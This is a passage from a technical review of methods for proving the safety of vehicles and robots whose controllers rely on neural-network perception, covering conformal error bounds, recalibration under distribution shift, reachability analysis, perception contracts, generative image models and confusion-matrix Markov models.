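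The score of a run is the largest gap between the model and reality, and the 90% bound for two-second runs is 1.34. A safety filter uses this bound as its margin and requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. The commands become large and positive, and the system crosses the limit within 0.64 seconds from any start between 0 and 1. The model's error also exceeds 1.34 in every run. This case is extreme because the model gets the direction of motion wrong. The error is also in the dynamics rather than in perception.

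### Scoring a room from its worst viewpoint

Perceive with Confidence, by Dixit and colleagues, avoids this circularity by using a score that does not depend on where the robot goes. The robot has to cross an unfamiliar room without hitting the furniture. A pre-trained network called 3DETR draws a three-dimensional box around each obstacle in the robot's depth measurements. Some boxes are too small or in the wrong place, so the method enlarges every box by the same distance q on each side.

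Calibration determines q. Let A be the space that the furniture in a room occupies, and B(s) the space inside the boxes that the network draws from position s. The score of the room is

U = the smallest q for which B(s), enlarged by q, contains A from every position s

Suppose the boxes in one room need an extra 5 cm from most positions, 20 cm from the doorway and 70 cm from a corner behind two chairs. The room's score is 70 cm, even if the robot would never go into that corner.

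Dixit and colleagues calibrated on 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m and containing one to five chairs from a library of real furniture designs. They evaluated the detector from a fixed set of 2,000 sampled positions in each room. They allowed failures in 15% of rooms and wanted 99% confidence that their calibration set was not unlucky. For 400 scores, the basic formula would select the 341st smallest, and requiring 99% confidence raises this to the 357th. The resulting bound was 0.75 m.

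The guarantee is that in at least 85% of new rooms from the same source, the enlarged boxes at every position contain all the furniture visible from there. Each room counts once, which suits errors that depend on the robot's state, because a hundred wrong estimates from one bad spot count the same as one. The guarantee does not cover furniture that is hidden or outside the camera's view, so the planner has to treat unseen space as possibly occupied.

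### Shrinking the boxes on the map

With 0.75 m added on each side, a chair 0.5 m wide becomes an obstacle 2 m wide. A map filter removes much of the excess as the robot moves. After each new view, the robot keeps a space marked as occupied only if it was already marked and also lies inside the new boxes. If one view places the 2 m box 0.4 m too far to the left and the next places it 0.4 m too far to the right, the overlap is 1.2 m wide. The overlap still contains the chair if the enlarged boxes from every position do.

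The filter needs a guarantee that covers all positions at once, because if a single view misses part of a chair, the filter deletes that part from the map and later views cannot restore it. A guarantee for single views would not be enough. If each view had an independent 15% chance of a miss, 96% of trips with 20 views would include at least one miss. The filter is also less useful when errors repeat. If neighbouring positions produce the same displaced box, their overlap is as large as before, and the map improves only once the robot reaches a different viewpoint.

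The planner enters only space that the map marks as free, and it avoids any state that would make a collision inevitable. If the map is correct and the robot knows its own position and dynamics, the robot does not collide. The method therefore also ensures that collisions occur in at most 15% of rooms.

### Changing one planner weight

The closest baseline in Dixit and colleagues' experiments also uses conformal prediction, but it enlarges the boxes just enough to contain the furniture in 85% of cases averaged over all rooms and positions, which takes only 0.05 m.

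To choose an intermediate goal, the planner adds the cost of getting there to the distance from there to the final goal. Dixit and colleagues raised the weight on this distance from 1 to 10 to change where the robot goes, and tested both methods in simulated rooms. A misdetection means the robot's map marked part of an obstacle as free at some point in the trip. The divergence measures how much the visited states differ from the calibration states.

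| Method | Weight | Misdetections | Collisions | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-averaged | 1 | 54% | 14% | 2.09 |
| State-averaged | 10 | 64% | 2% | 2.72 |
| Worst-state | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| Worst-state | 10 | 2% | 0% | 2.04 |

Dixit and colleagues conclude that a larger shift leads to more misdetections, but the evidence for this is weak for the state-averaged method. With 100 independent rooms per setting, a difference as large as that between 54% and 64% would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Collisions fell from 14% to 2%, a change that is much harder to attribute to chance and is in the opposite direction. A misdetection causes a collision only if the robot drives through the misread space, and the new weight may have led the robot along paths that avoided such spaces.

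The table therefore shows that the baseline's collision rate can change sevenfold with a planner setting that its calibration does not account for, but not that a larger shift makes the robot less safe.

The baseline also has a disadvantage unrelated to the shift. It limits errors per view, but the test counts whole trips, and the map filter makes every miss permanent. Many trips could therefore include a misdetection even if the robot visited exactly the calibration states. A fairer baseline would score each calibration run by its worst view along the planner's own path, and then change the planner. Neither of the other two baselines, the original detector and a retrained one, does this.

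The second and fourth columns of numbers allow a better comparison of the methods. The worst-state method at weight 10 and the state-averaged method at weight 1 had almost the same divergence (2.04 and 2.09), but the first had misdetections in 2% of trips and the second in 54%. The worst-state robot also left the calibration distribution, but its larger boxes covered the errors it met there. Any method that added 0.75 m would have given the same protection, but the calibration finds that distance without information about the planner.

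### Thirty rooms with real chairs

Dixit and colleagues then tested both methods on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in 30 layouts of real chairs that were not in the calibration data. The worst-state method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 m and the state-averaged method by 0.02 m, slightly less than in the simulations. The robot was safe in 90% of trials with the worst-state method. With the state-averaged method, it had misdetections in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Path lengths were similar for the two methods.

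The 90% is above the guaranteed 85%, but 30 trials are too few to confirm the guarantee, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 98%. The real layouts also came from a different source than the calibration rooms, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them. The calibration rooms had one to five chairs in random places, whereas the real layouts had four to eight and included tight clusters, hidden goals and narrow gaps. The result is encouraging because the real layouts were probably harder, but it is evidence more about robustness than about the guarantee.

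### What the worst viewpoint costs

The method assumes that obstacles don't move. Once the filter has cleared a space, it never marks that space as occupied again, so if a person walked into the space, the map would not show them.

The 2,000 sampled positions also represent all the positions in the room. They would be about 18 cm apart if spread evenly over the floor, and farther apart if they also had to cover different headings. The planner uses the same samples, but the robot also takes measurements between them, so calibration can miss faults that occur only between samples, just as the grid of taxiing pictures can.

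A wider margin can also keep the robot from reaching its goal. Dixit and colleagues split the rooms between retraining the detector and calibration. With 200 rooms for each, the bound was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of tests. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the bound rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76%. With 100 calibration scores, the required confidence means using roughly the 94th smallest as the bound, so a few difficult rooms can determine it. The robot had no collisions with either split.

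The bound would be much larger for the runway with the misleading stripe. If more than 15% of the runways in the calibration set had such a stripe, the bound would be at least 6 m everywhere, including at the centreline, where the estimates are correct. On a runway that extends 10 m to each side, a 6 m margin leaves little room to steer. Using a different bound for each region can avoid this, but then the verification has to track which region the vehicle is in.

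### Recalibrating until the bound settles

Other methods calibrate on the states that the controller visits. Their margins can be smaller, but they need a limit on how much the data shift for a given change in the controller. Researchers have mostly tested them on problems where the shift comes from other agents' reactions or from errors in a model of the dynamics.

The simplest approach is to recalibrate after each change. In the example with Q(r) = 0.3 + 0.25 r, the margin goes from 0.30 m to 0.375 m, then 0.394 m, and approaches 0.40 m, where calibration returns the margin already in use. As with repeated retraining in performative prediction, the process settles because each round changes the margin less than the one before.

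Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, prove a general version for vehicles that react to each other. One vehicle predicts the paths of the others and keeps a margin for its prediction errors. The others respond to its new behaviour, so their paths change and the old errors no longer apply. Repeated calibration converges to a single distribution of paths if

L_MPC × L_CP < 1

L_MPC limits how much the paths change when the margin changes, and L_CP limits how much the calibrated margin changes when the paths change. Together, these limits form a contraction condition, under which each round shrinks the distance to the final distribution.

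The simulations with two vehicles allowed up to 15% of true positions to fall outside the predicted bounds, and only one vehicle used conformal bounds. The simulations with three vehicles allowed up to 10%, and all three vehicles used conformal bounds.

| Vehicles | Calibration | Positions outside bounds | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
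| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| 3 | Once | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 11.03% | 1% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

A single calibration was too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. An engineer therefore cannot correct for the shift by always raising or always lowering the bound a little.

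With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining ended slightly above the 10% limit. When Binny and Dixit continued past the fourth round, the bounds began to change again, and they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. A contraction cannot have an unstable fixed point, so the contraction condition probably did not hold in that test.

The guarantee also applies only at the fixed point. In the numerical example, every margin on the way to 0.40 m is slightly too small for the controller that uses it, so a real vehicle would drive with an inadequate margin until the margin converged.

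### Limiting the change at each update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make each round valid. They assume that if two runs start from the same state but use margins r and r′, their scores differ by at most κ |r′ − r|. If q is the bound measured under the old margin r, the new margin must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|

The last term compensates in advance for the shift that the update will cause. In the example, κ is 0.25, r is 0 and q is 0.30 m. The smallest solution is 0.30/(1 − 0.25) = 0.40 m, so the first update gives a valid margin. The update has a simple formula whenever κ is below 1. If κ is below 1/3, the margins also converge, apart from sampling error.

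The main test was a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, where the margin had to cover the model error in at least 90% of runs. A single calibration did so in 66.8% of runs, recalibrating each round without the extra term in 87.2%, and the full method in 99.8%. But all three controllers kept every run safe, so the experiment shows that the method produces valid bounds but not that they prevented accidents. In a second test, balancing a pendulum, a single calibration worked well.

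Finding κ is difficult. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a value from the smoothness of the system, but it grows exponentially with the length of the run. They suggest that engineers could estimate a smaller value from data.

A spurious equilibrium rules out a useful κ and also violates the condition for repeated retraining. In the painted-stripe example, a vehicle that starts at 7.1 m jumps past the misread band when the gain is 0.30 but ends at the stripe when the gain is 0.29. Lowering the gain by 0.01 therefore raises the largest error of the run from 0 to about 6 m.

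*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of robots. Each mission produces one score for each type of robot, and the user can allow a fraction of the robots, such as one in five, to exceed their bounds. The robots' errors within a mission may depend on each other, so the sample size is the number of missions. A failure probability of 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 missions, however many robots take part. The method also needs a cautious starting margin that is already valid. The team returns to this margin if no update satisfies the inequality.

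One of their tests resembles the perception problem. Several robots estimate a moving target's position from their own measurements. Changing the margins changes where the robots go and therefore what they measure.

### Widening the bound to allow for a shift

If the total variation distance between the distributions of the calibration scores and the new scores is at most δ, an engineer can compensate by raising the quantile by δ. For example, to keep the failure rate at or below 15% when δ is 5 percentage points, the engineer uses the bound that covers 90% of the calibration scores instead of 85%. This works only if δ is smaller than the allowed failure rate.

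*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a car approaching a crossing. The car predicts how pedestrians will move, and the pedestrians react to the car. The method divides the possible situations into small regions and calibrates each one separately. It assumes that the distribution of prediction errors changes by at most L_R per unit of distance between situations, so the shift within a region is at most L_R times the region's diameter.

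With L_R set to zero, which is ordinary conformal prediction, about 3.5% of simulated runs ended in a collision. Raising L_R reduced this to 0.3%. But raising L_R widens the bound, which makes any planner more cautious, so the drop in collisions does not show that the assumed shift was correct. With one, five and nine pedestrians and a simple vehicle model, the car succeeded in 99.5% to 100% of runs, compared with 92.5% to 97% for a method that adjusts its bounds based on recent errors. With a second vehicle model, both methods succeeded in every run.

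When Wang and colleagues used larger regions, plentiful data from slow, easy situations diluted the data from fast ones, so the bound at high speed shrank and collisions increased.

These experiments assume that the car observes the state perfectly, and the method would work poorly for some perception errors. If a camera's error depends only on position, the error distributions at two nearby points again have a total variation distance of 100%, even if the errors differ by only a millimetre, so no limit on L_R holds. Random changes in light between runs could spread the errors enough for the distributions at nearby points to overlap.

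### Staying close to a policy known to be safe

An engineer can also limit how much the controller changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, whose risk is already acceptable, and a new policy that should perform better. Both must choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

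Suppose the safe policy passes an obstacle on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10%, while the new policy passes on the left 20% of the time and on the right 80%. With β = 2, the limit for the right side is 20%. Both sides then have 20%, and rescaling makes each 50%. In the safe policy's records, 1% of passes on the left and 4% of passes on the right failed. Each recorded pass on the right counts five times because its probability has risen from 10% to 50%. The estimated failure rate of the mixed policy is 2.5%.

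The method starts with a small β and raises it until a cautious version of this estimate reaches the allowed risk. The guarantee limits the average risk, with an extra term for how much β depends on any single recorded example.

Prinster and colleagues tested this form of control in two tasks, choosing training data and designing sequences, but not on robots. Without control, more than 80% of the proposed sequences in the design task broke the constraints. Moderate limits reduced this share and slightly improved the best designs, because the program wasted fewer trials.

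The guarantee assumes that the distribution of situations in which the policy acts stays the same. A vehicle's steering violates this assumption as soon as it changes the next image. Treating a whole run as a single action would avoid this, but the ratios between the new and old policies' command probabilities then multiply. If a new policy raises the probability of each command in a run by 5%, the ratio after 100 commands is about 131. A fixed steering law such as the taxiing aircraft's always gives the same command for the same estimates. A slightly different gain produces a command that the old law would never have given in that state, so the ratio is infinite after a single step.

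## Verifying the whole loop with error bounds that vary by state

A calibrated bound limits the error of each estimate, but a proof of safety has to cover a vehicle acting on hundreds of estimates. Verification software starts from the set of possible initial states, computes a set containing every state the vehicle could be in one step later for any permitted error, and repeats the calculation from that set. If none of these reachable sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe as long as its errors stay within the bounds. The success of such a proof depends heavily on whether the bound is the same in every state.

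### One bound for every state

On the runway with the painted stripe at 6 m, a vehicle that starts 4 m from the centreline, with a controller gain of 0.1, gets correct estimates all the way and reaches the centreline. An engineer who wants to prove that it stays within 5 m, using a single error bound for the whole runway, must set the bound at 6 m because that is the network's largest error there. The software then has to allow for an estimate of −2 m at the start, which would move the vehicle out to 4.2 m, and for equally large errors afterwards. After seven steps the vehicle could be more than 5 m out, so the proof fails although the vehicle is safe.

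A tighter bound can cause the opposite mistake. If only 0.5% of the test images come from the misread band, a bound that covers 99% of the images is zero. With that bound, the software would report that a vehicle starting at 10 m reaches the centreline, when it actually settles at the stripe.

An error bound of 6 m for positions between 5 and 7 m, and zero elsewhere, avoids both mistakes. The software can prove that the vehicle starting at 4 m is safe, and it can't prove that the one starting at 10 m gets past the stripe.

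Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, compared a single error bound with bounds that vary by state on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task. A car too weak to climb a hill directly has to roll back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller also receives the true speed. With one error bound for the whole 1.8-unit track, the widest reachable set covered 0.939 units, about half the track. Using seven regions, each with its own bound, reduced this to 0.115 units.

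### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a simple description of what a network may output in each state, chosen so that the vehicle is safe whenever the network's outputs satisfy it. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues built such contracts for a small electric vehicle that follows a lane in simulation. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and other software then converts them into an offset and a heading error.

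The method divides the states into cells. The finest grid had 160 cells, each covering 30 cm of offset and 1.5° of heading. In each cell, the contract permits every output z that satisfies

‖z − (A z* + b)‖ ≤ r

where z* is the true offset and heading error. A and b come from a linear regression on the network's outputs in that cell, so the centre of the permitted set includes the network's average bias. The radius r comes from the controller and the dynamics instead of the data. An optimisation program finds the nearest output that would make the vehicle break the safety requirement at the next step, and sets r just short of it.

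The vehicle is therefore safe by construction if the network keeps to the contract. Hsieh and colleagues also inserted the contract into the controller's C code and confirmed the result with a program checker. They then measured how often the real network kept to the contract, using at least 300 images per cell. The share of outputs inside the permitted set, which they call the contract's precision, was above 90% in several cells of the finest grid.

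With 300 images, the true precision of a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured value, with 90% confidence. This applies to one cell at a time. For the same confidence in all 160 cells at once, the margin would have to be about 11 points.

Precision was lowest where the car was centred and pointing straight ahead. The safety requirement was that the combined offset and heading error never grow, and a car with no error can't meet it unless its estimates are perfect. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the car stay within a fixed distance of this ideal state, precision was no longer low in the central cells, but it remained low in cells where the car was far to one side and pointing further outwards. Results were similar for a robot driving between rows of crops.

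Neither requirement rules out a trap. If a vehicle rests 6 m from the centreline, its error never grows, so a contract would have to require the error to shrink to exclude spurious equilibria.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe, partly because precision averages over environments. The images covered six environments: three types of road, each in two kinds of light. If the network breaks the contract in only one environment, the precision is 83%, but a car in that environment gets a forbidden output every time it is in the cell.

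### A separate conformal bound for each region

A contract is derived from the safety requirement and then checked against data. Waite and colleagues instead use recorded errors to set the bounds, then compute where the vehicle can go. They divide the state space into M regions and score each recorded run by its largest error in each region. Conformal prediction then turns each region's scores into a bound for that region.

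Every region uses up part of the allowed failure probability. If region i may fail with probability α(i), the chance that a run exceeds any of its bounds is at most

α(1) + α(2) + … + α(M)

When a total of 5% is divided among seven equal regions, each gets about 0.7%. The Mountain Car test used 1,500 runs to set the bounds. With one region, the bound is the 75th largest score. With seven, each bound is the tenth largest score if every run enters every region. Dividing the track separates good perception from bad, but it also makes each bound depend on more extreme errors. A region that fewer than 139 runs enter would have no finite bound.

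Boundary placement also matters. With equally wide regions, the widest reachable set was 0.230 for four regions but 0.520 for five. Waite and colleagues instead placed the boundaries with a search program that favoured tight bounds in states the car visits often and early, because early errors have more time to spread.

In their follow-up, Geng and colleagues also had the program choose how to divide the 5% among the regions. Giving a region with large errors a bigger share lowers that region's error bound. The change reduced the total size of the reachable sets by only 3.5% at most.

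Both papers compare their method with bounds that vary by time step instead of state. In the first, the widest reachable set was about half as wide as with the time-based method. The follow-up gave the time-based method more data for tuning, and the advantage fell to about a third. Added up over all 90 steps, the sets were 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds when the method used seven regions, but larger when it used two or three.

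Error bounds that vary by state take more computing time. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the software has to follow each part separately, because the possible errors differ between regions. The calculation with seven regions took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based bounds.

Geng and colleagues' other test system was a simulated one-tenth-scale car that uses LiDAR to turn a corner in a corridor. Most of the large errors occurred near the corner. The controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. Whenever both signs are possible, the calculation splits in two, so the number of branches can grow exponentially.

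To limit this, the software groups branches whose reachable sets have nearby centres and replaces each group with one set that encloses them all. The enclosing set also contains states that no branch could reach, so merging makes the analysis less precise.

| Maximum number of branches | Total area of reachable sets | Proven distance from the walls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 9.0 cm | 49 hours |
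| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.9 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 21.0 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 21.0 cm | 213 hours |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 21.0 cm | 336 hours |

The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before most of the branches exist, so allowing more than 100 branches doesn't improve the proven distance. Regional bounds hardly helped here. The best time-based result had an area of 2.469 m², only 0.5% larger than the area with nine regions and 300 branches, and its proven distance was about 1 cm shorter. But the regional bounds covered 97.5% of the test runs, compared with 94.6% for the time-based bounds.

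A regional bound also leaves out the sign of the error. If a network always places the car 20 cm too far to the left in some region, the software has to allow for an error of up to 20 cm in either direction that can change at every step. On the runway with the stripe, the software could prove neither that a vehicle gets through the band nor that it stays there.

### Why the bounds belong to one controller

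All the data behind these bounds come from runs of the controller that the engineers want to verify. Waite and colleagues state this assumption and leave data from other controllers to future work.

Error bounds recorded with one controller can be wrong for another, as the stripe example shows. Suppose engineers record vehicles that start between 7 and 10 m with a gain of 0.5. All of them jump over the misread band, so every recorded error is zero. Geng and colleagues' method merges a region that has no data into a neighbouring one, preferably the neighbour with the lowest bound, so the band also gets a bound of zero. This is correct for the recorded controller, because its vehicles never enter the band. But if the engineers lower the gain to 0.1 and keep the bounds, the software reports that every vehicle reaches the centreline, when they all settle at the stripe.

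Engineers could remove this dependence by adapting the method that scores a room by its worst viewpoint. Each runway in the calibration set would get one score per region, the largest error at any sampled position in that region, whether or not a vehicle goes there. The bounds would be wider, but they would stay the same when the gain changes.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

Lin, Pinto and Bansal's method, RoVer-CoRe, applies the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation behind the failure maps to a controller whose estimates may be wrong. It assumes that an adversary chooses the error at every moment, within a fixed limit. With V for the smallest future distance to the edge, as before, the equation becomes

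min( ∂V/∂t + min over e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e)), l(x) − V ) = 0

where e ranges over all permitted errors. The inner minimum picks the error that does the most harm. For the taxiing aircraft's steering law, the program can find it exactly.

Lin and colleagues took the error limits from a set of test images and checked whether an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, stays on the runway for 20 seconds. It provably does with limits that cover 99.68% of the test errors, but not with limits that cover 99.7%. Covering another two images in 10,000 changes the result because the largest errors are much larger than the rest. They also used the calculation to find other steering gains that are safe at 99.7%.

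An adversary may seem far too pessimistic, but for this aircraft the most harmful errors are almost constant. The steering law stops turning the aircraft when its offset and heading terms cancel, so a constant offset error e(d) and heading error e(θ) hold it at

d = −(e(d) + 0.59 e(θ))

with offsets in metres and headings in degrees. The factor 0.59 is the heading gain divided by the offset gain. An offset error of 4 m and a heading error of 10° in the same direction hold the aircraft 9.9 m from the centreline, just inside the 10 m limit. In the small-angle approximation, errors of the same size that vary over time can push it only about 1% further. A network with a lasting bias could therefore do nearly as much harm as the adversary. The pessimism lies in allowing such a bias in every state.

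The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32% of errors. How much they matter depends on where they occur, which a histogram of error sizes does not show, so the rest of this paragraph is inference rather than a result from the paper. If the large errors are scattered at random and the controller uses one picture per second, about 94% of 20-second runs would contain none of them. If they all come from one pose on one stretch of runway, an aircraft that enters that pose would get a large error from every picture until it leaves, and the proof would no longer apply to it.

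Chakraborty and Bansal's maps of the same taxiing task make it plausible that errors cluster, because the worst ones came from particular poses near the edges and from the stretch with the misleading side marking. But those failures started well away from the centreline. A real aircraft that starts on the centreline may never reach such states, so it could be safe even at error bounds where the proof fails.

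The equation allows the error limit to vary from state to state. Engineers could render several pictures at each grid point in different weather, and let the adversary choose only from the range of errors found there. With a single picture per point, the range shrinks to one value and the calculation gives the original failure map. Using several pictures would combine the strengths of both methods, but rendering them would take hours, as it did for the maps.

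The error limit already varies in Lin and colleagues' second example, in which a rover drives through the lunar night and tracks its position with a camera. While its lights are off, the limit rises by 0.1 m per second in each direction and by about 1.1° per second in heading. Switching on the lights resets the limit to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, the calculation gives the longest time the rover can safely drive in the dark, and a simple rule then switches on the lights only when necessary.

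Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point, with random errors inside the same limits. Many unsafe states looked safe in all 10,000 runs, although some permitted sequence of errors leads from them to a collision. This is probably because random errors partly cancel, while the harmful sequences keep pushing the system in one direction.

### Generating the picture for each state

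The methods so far replace both the camera and the network with a set of possible errors. Another approach keeps the network and replaces only the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained an image generator for the taxiing aircraft. It takes the offset, the heading error and two numbers that account for other variation, and produces the 8 × 16 pixel image that the controller uses. Together, the generator and the controller form a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

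Existing software can bound the steering angle that such a network outputs over a small cell of states. Katz and colleagues computed which cells the aircraft could enter next from each cell, then traced these transitions from cell to cell. They proved that, for every picture the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centreline within a few seconds.

This approach keeps the sign of a systematic error. If the generator draws the stripe correctly, the software can prove that the vehicle is trapped. With a symmetric bound, it could prove neither that the vehicle is trapped nor that it escapes.

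The main risk is a real picture that the generator can't produce. To measure this risk, Katz and colleagues found the closest generated picture to each training picture and looked at how the distances were distributed. But two pictures that differ by only a few pixels can lead to very different estimates. For example, a side marking may cover only a few pixels and still move the estimated offset by metres.

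Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, describe how to extend such a proof to the real camera. For every state and environment, some generated picture must differ from the real one by at most ε, and the software must check all pictures within ε of a generated one. The proof then covers the real camera in principle, but the enlarged set also contains pictures that no camera would take, including some that mislead the network badly. If ε is large, these pictures alone are likely to make the proof fail.

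To save computing time, Ma and colleagues verify only a random sample of starting states, though for all the generator's environments. If the software proves a share v of N sampled states safe, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

v − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

If all 1,000 samples are proved safe, we can be 95% confident that at least 95.7% of the state space is safe. The remaining 4.3% could all lie in one region.

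In Akinwande and colleagues' stochastic world model, introduced in the section on simulated failures, the extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting rather than abstract noise values, so the proof covers a known range of conditions. The model for colour pictures has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million in an earlier generator, and reproduces unseen frames better. Akinwande and colleagues also compared the perception network's distance estimates for real and generated frames, which is more informative than comparing pixels. However, they plotted the median and the middle half of the estimates, so rare large errors would not appear.

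Their proofs allow the lighting to change freely at every step, although it stays fixed within each training run. The proofs remain valid because they also cover constant lighting, but they have to rule out failures that could happen only if the light changed impossibly fast.

Better perception can also be harder to verify. In ten hours on a graphics card, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network and 10 with a larger network of a different type. The larger network's average distance error was less than half that of the smaller one.

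Engineers don't need a learned generator when they know exactly how a picture depends on the state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides a simple scene into parts, such as the two links of a robot arm, and describes how each part moves and turns in the picture. The method uses these rules to compute limits for every pixel and then for every future state. These limits are guaranteed to contain everything the rules allow, whereas a learned generator may leave out pictures that occur in practice. The tests used simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum, and no such complete set of rules exists for a real road.

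### Confusion matrices

The methods above check whether an accident is possible, apart from a small allowance for failed bounds or unsampled starts. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how likely one is. They studied Boeing's TaxiNet and divided the plane's headings into three classes and its offsets into a few more. For each true class, a confusion matrix counts how often the network reports each class. The matrix for headings comes from 11,108 images.

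| True class | Reported as 0 | Reported as 1 | Reported as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| 1 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| 2 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

These shares become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step the chain draws a reported offset and heading at random, the controller acts on them, and the plane moves. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the plane ever gets more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it.

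The matrix records the direction of the errors. For example, a plane in class 2 is more likely to be reported in class 0 than in class 1. But all images from a class are combined in the same row, regardless of the offset, the light or the stretch of taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat offset and heading as independent to keep the model simple, and note that a joint matrix would be more precise.

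Averaging can hide long runs of errors. In class 0 the network is wrong 32.5% of the time, so in the model the chance of ten wrong headings in a row is about 0.0013%. If half the images came from a stretch where the network is always right and half from one where it is wrong 65% of the time, the matrix would be the same. But on the bad stretch the chance of ten wrong headings in a row would be 1.3%, a thousand times higher, even if the errors there were independent. Errors that repeat with position would last even longer. Averaging can also overstate the danger when most of the errors come from states that the controller avoids.

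The remedy for averaging over different states is a separate matrix for each combination of heading, offset and stretch, but 100 combinations would leave only about 111 images for each. An error rate of 30% would then be uncertain by about 8.5 percentage points either way, compared with 1.1 points for all 7,035 images in class 0. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the final accident probability, which account for the limited number of images but not for the averaging. The intervals also help with entries such as the zero in the second row, where the true error rate could still be about 0.14% even though no such error occurred in 2,101 images.

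### What survives a change of controller

These proofs all use the controller's commands, so engineers who replace the controller have to redo at least part of each proof. In most cases, they can keep the perception data or the image model and repeat only the calculation.

| Method | How it treats error | After a change of controller | What engineers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | Adversarial, within a set centred on the average bias | Recompute the permitted sets and check them on the same images | That the network keeps to the contract |
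| Regional conformal bounds | Adversarial, up to a limit for each region | Record new runs | That new runs resemble the recorded ones |
| RoVer-CoRe | Adversarial, up to a limit that may change over time | Recompute with the same limits | That no error in the visited states exceeds the limit |
| Image generator or world model | A function of the state and a few extra inputs | Repeat the proof with the same generator | That generated pictures are close enough to real ones |
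| Geometric rules | A function of the state | Repeat the proof with the same rules | That the rules describe the real scene |
| Confusion matrix | Random, drawn again at each step | Recompute with the same matrix | That one row describes every state in its class |

Reusing data is only safe if the data cover the states that the new controller visits. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 states spread evenly over positions up to 11 m on either side of the centreline and headings up to 30° on either side of straight ahead, so a different steering law would probably stay within that range. Ma and colleagues' pictures for simulated lane following cover only positions within 0.8 m of the lane centre, so the generator was not trained on the views that a controller would encounter if it drifted further.

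Akinwande and colleagues trained their world model on runs in which the controller acted on the true state. A controller that overestimates the distance to an obstacle brakes late, so the car is still moving fast when it gets close. The training runs contain few pictures of such states unless the runs started in them, so the generated pictures could be least accurate in the states that perception errors lead to.

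## Controllers and monitors that avoid or leave poorly perceived states

When a safety proof fails because perception is poor in some region, engineers can plan routes that avoid the region, add a monitor that gets the vehicle out of it, or retrain the network on images taken there. All three require information about where perception is wrong, and a vehicle resting at a spurious equilibrium provides very little of it.

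### Staying close to landmarks

Before satellite navigation, sailors often kept near the coast because they could work out their position from the land. *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots* (Roy and Thrun) applies this idea to Minerva, a robot that gave tours of the Smithsonian National Museum of American History for two weeks in 1998. Minerva found its position by comparing laser measurements with a map. In the middle of the large halls, the walls were out of the laser's range, and visitors could make its measurements misleading.

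An ordinary planner looks for the shortest path. Roy and Thrun gave the planner one more coordinate besides position and heading, the entropy

H = − ∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

where p(x) is the probability that the robot is at pose x. H rises as the robot becomes less certain. For each pose and level of uncertainty, the program calculates in advance how a movement followed by a laser reading would change H on average. The planner then charges for distance and gives a smaller reward for reaching the goal with a high H. On the museum map, its paths went towards a wall or other obstacle, where the robot could fix its position, and only then to the goal. Uncertainty at the goal was lower than with the shortest path at every laser range, and the advantage was greatest at short ranges. A version by Roy, Burgard and colleagues (1999), in *Coastal Navigation*, also took account of how crowded each area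 was.

The method needs an accurate map and treats p(x) as a single bell curve. Roy and Thrun acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption often fails for moving robots. A vehicle that can't distinguish the painted stripe at 6 m from the centreline should give each position a probability of one half. A single bell curve would be centred at 3 m, where the vehicle certainly isn't. If the software picks the wrong position instead, H is low and the planner adds no detour.

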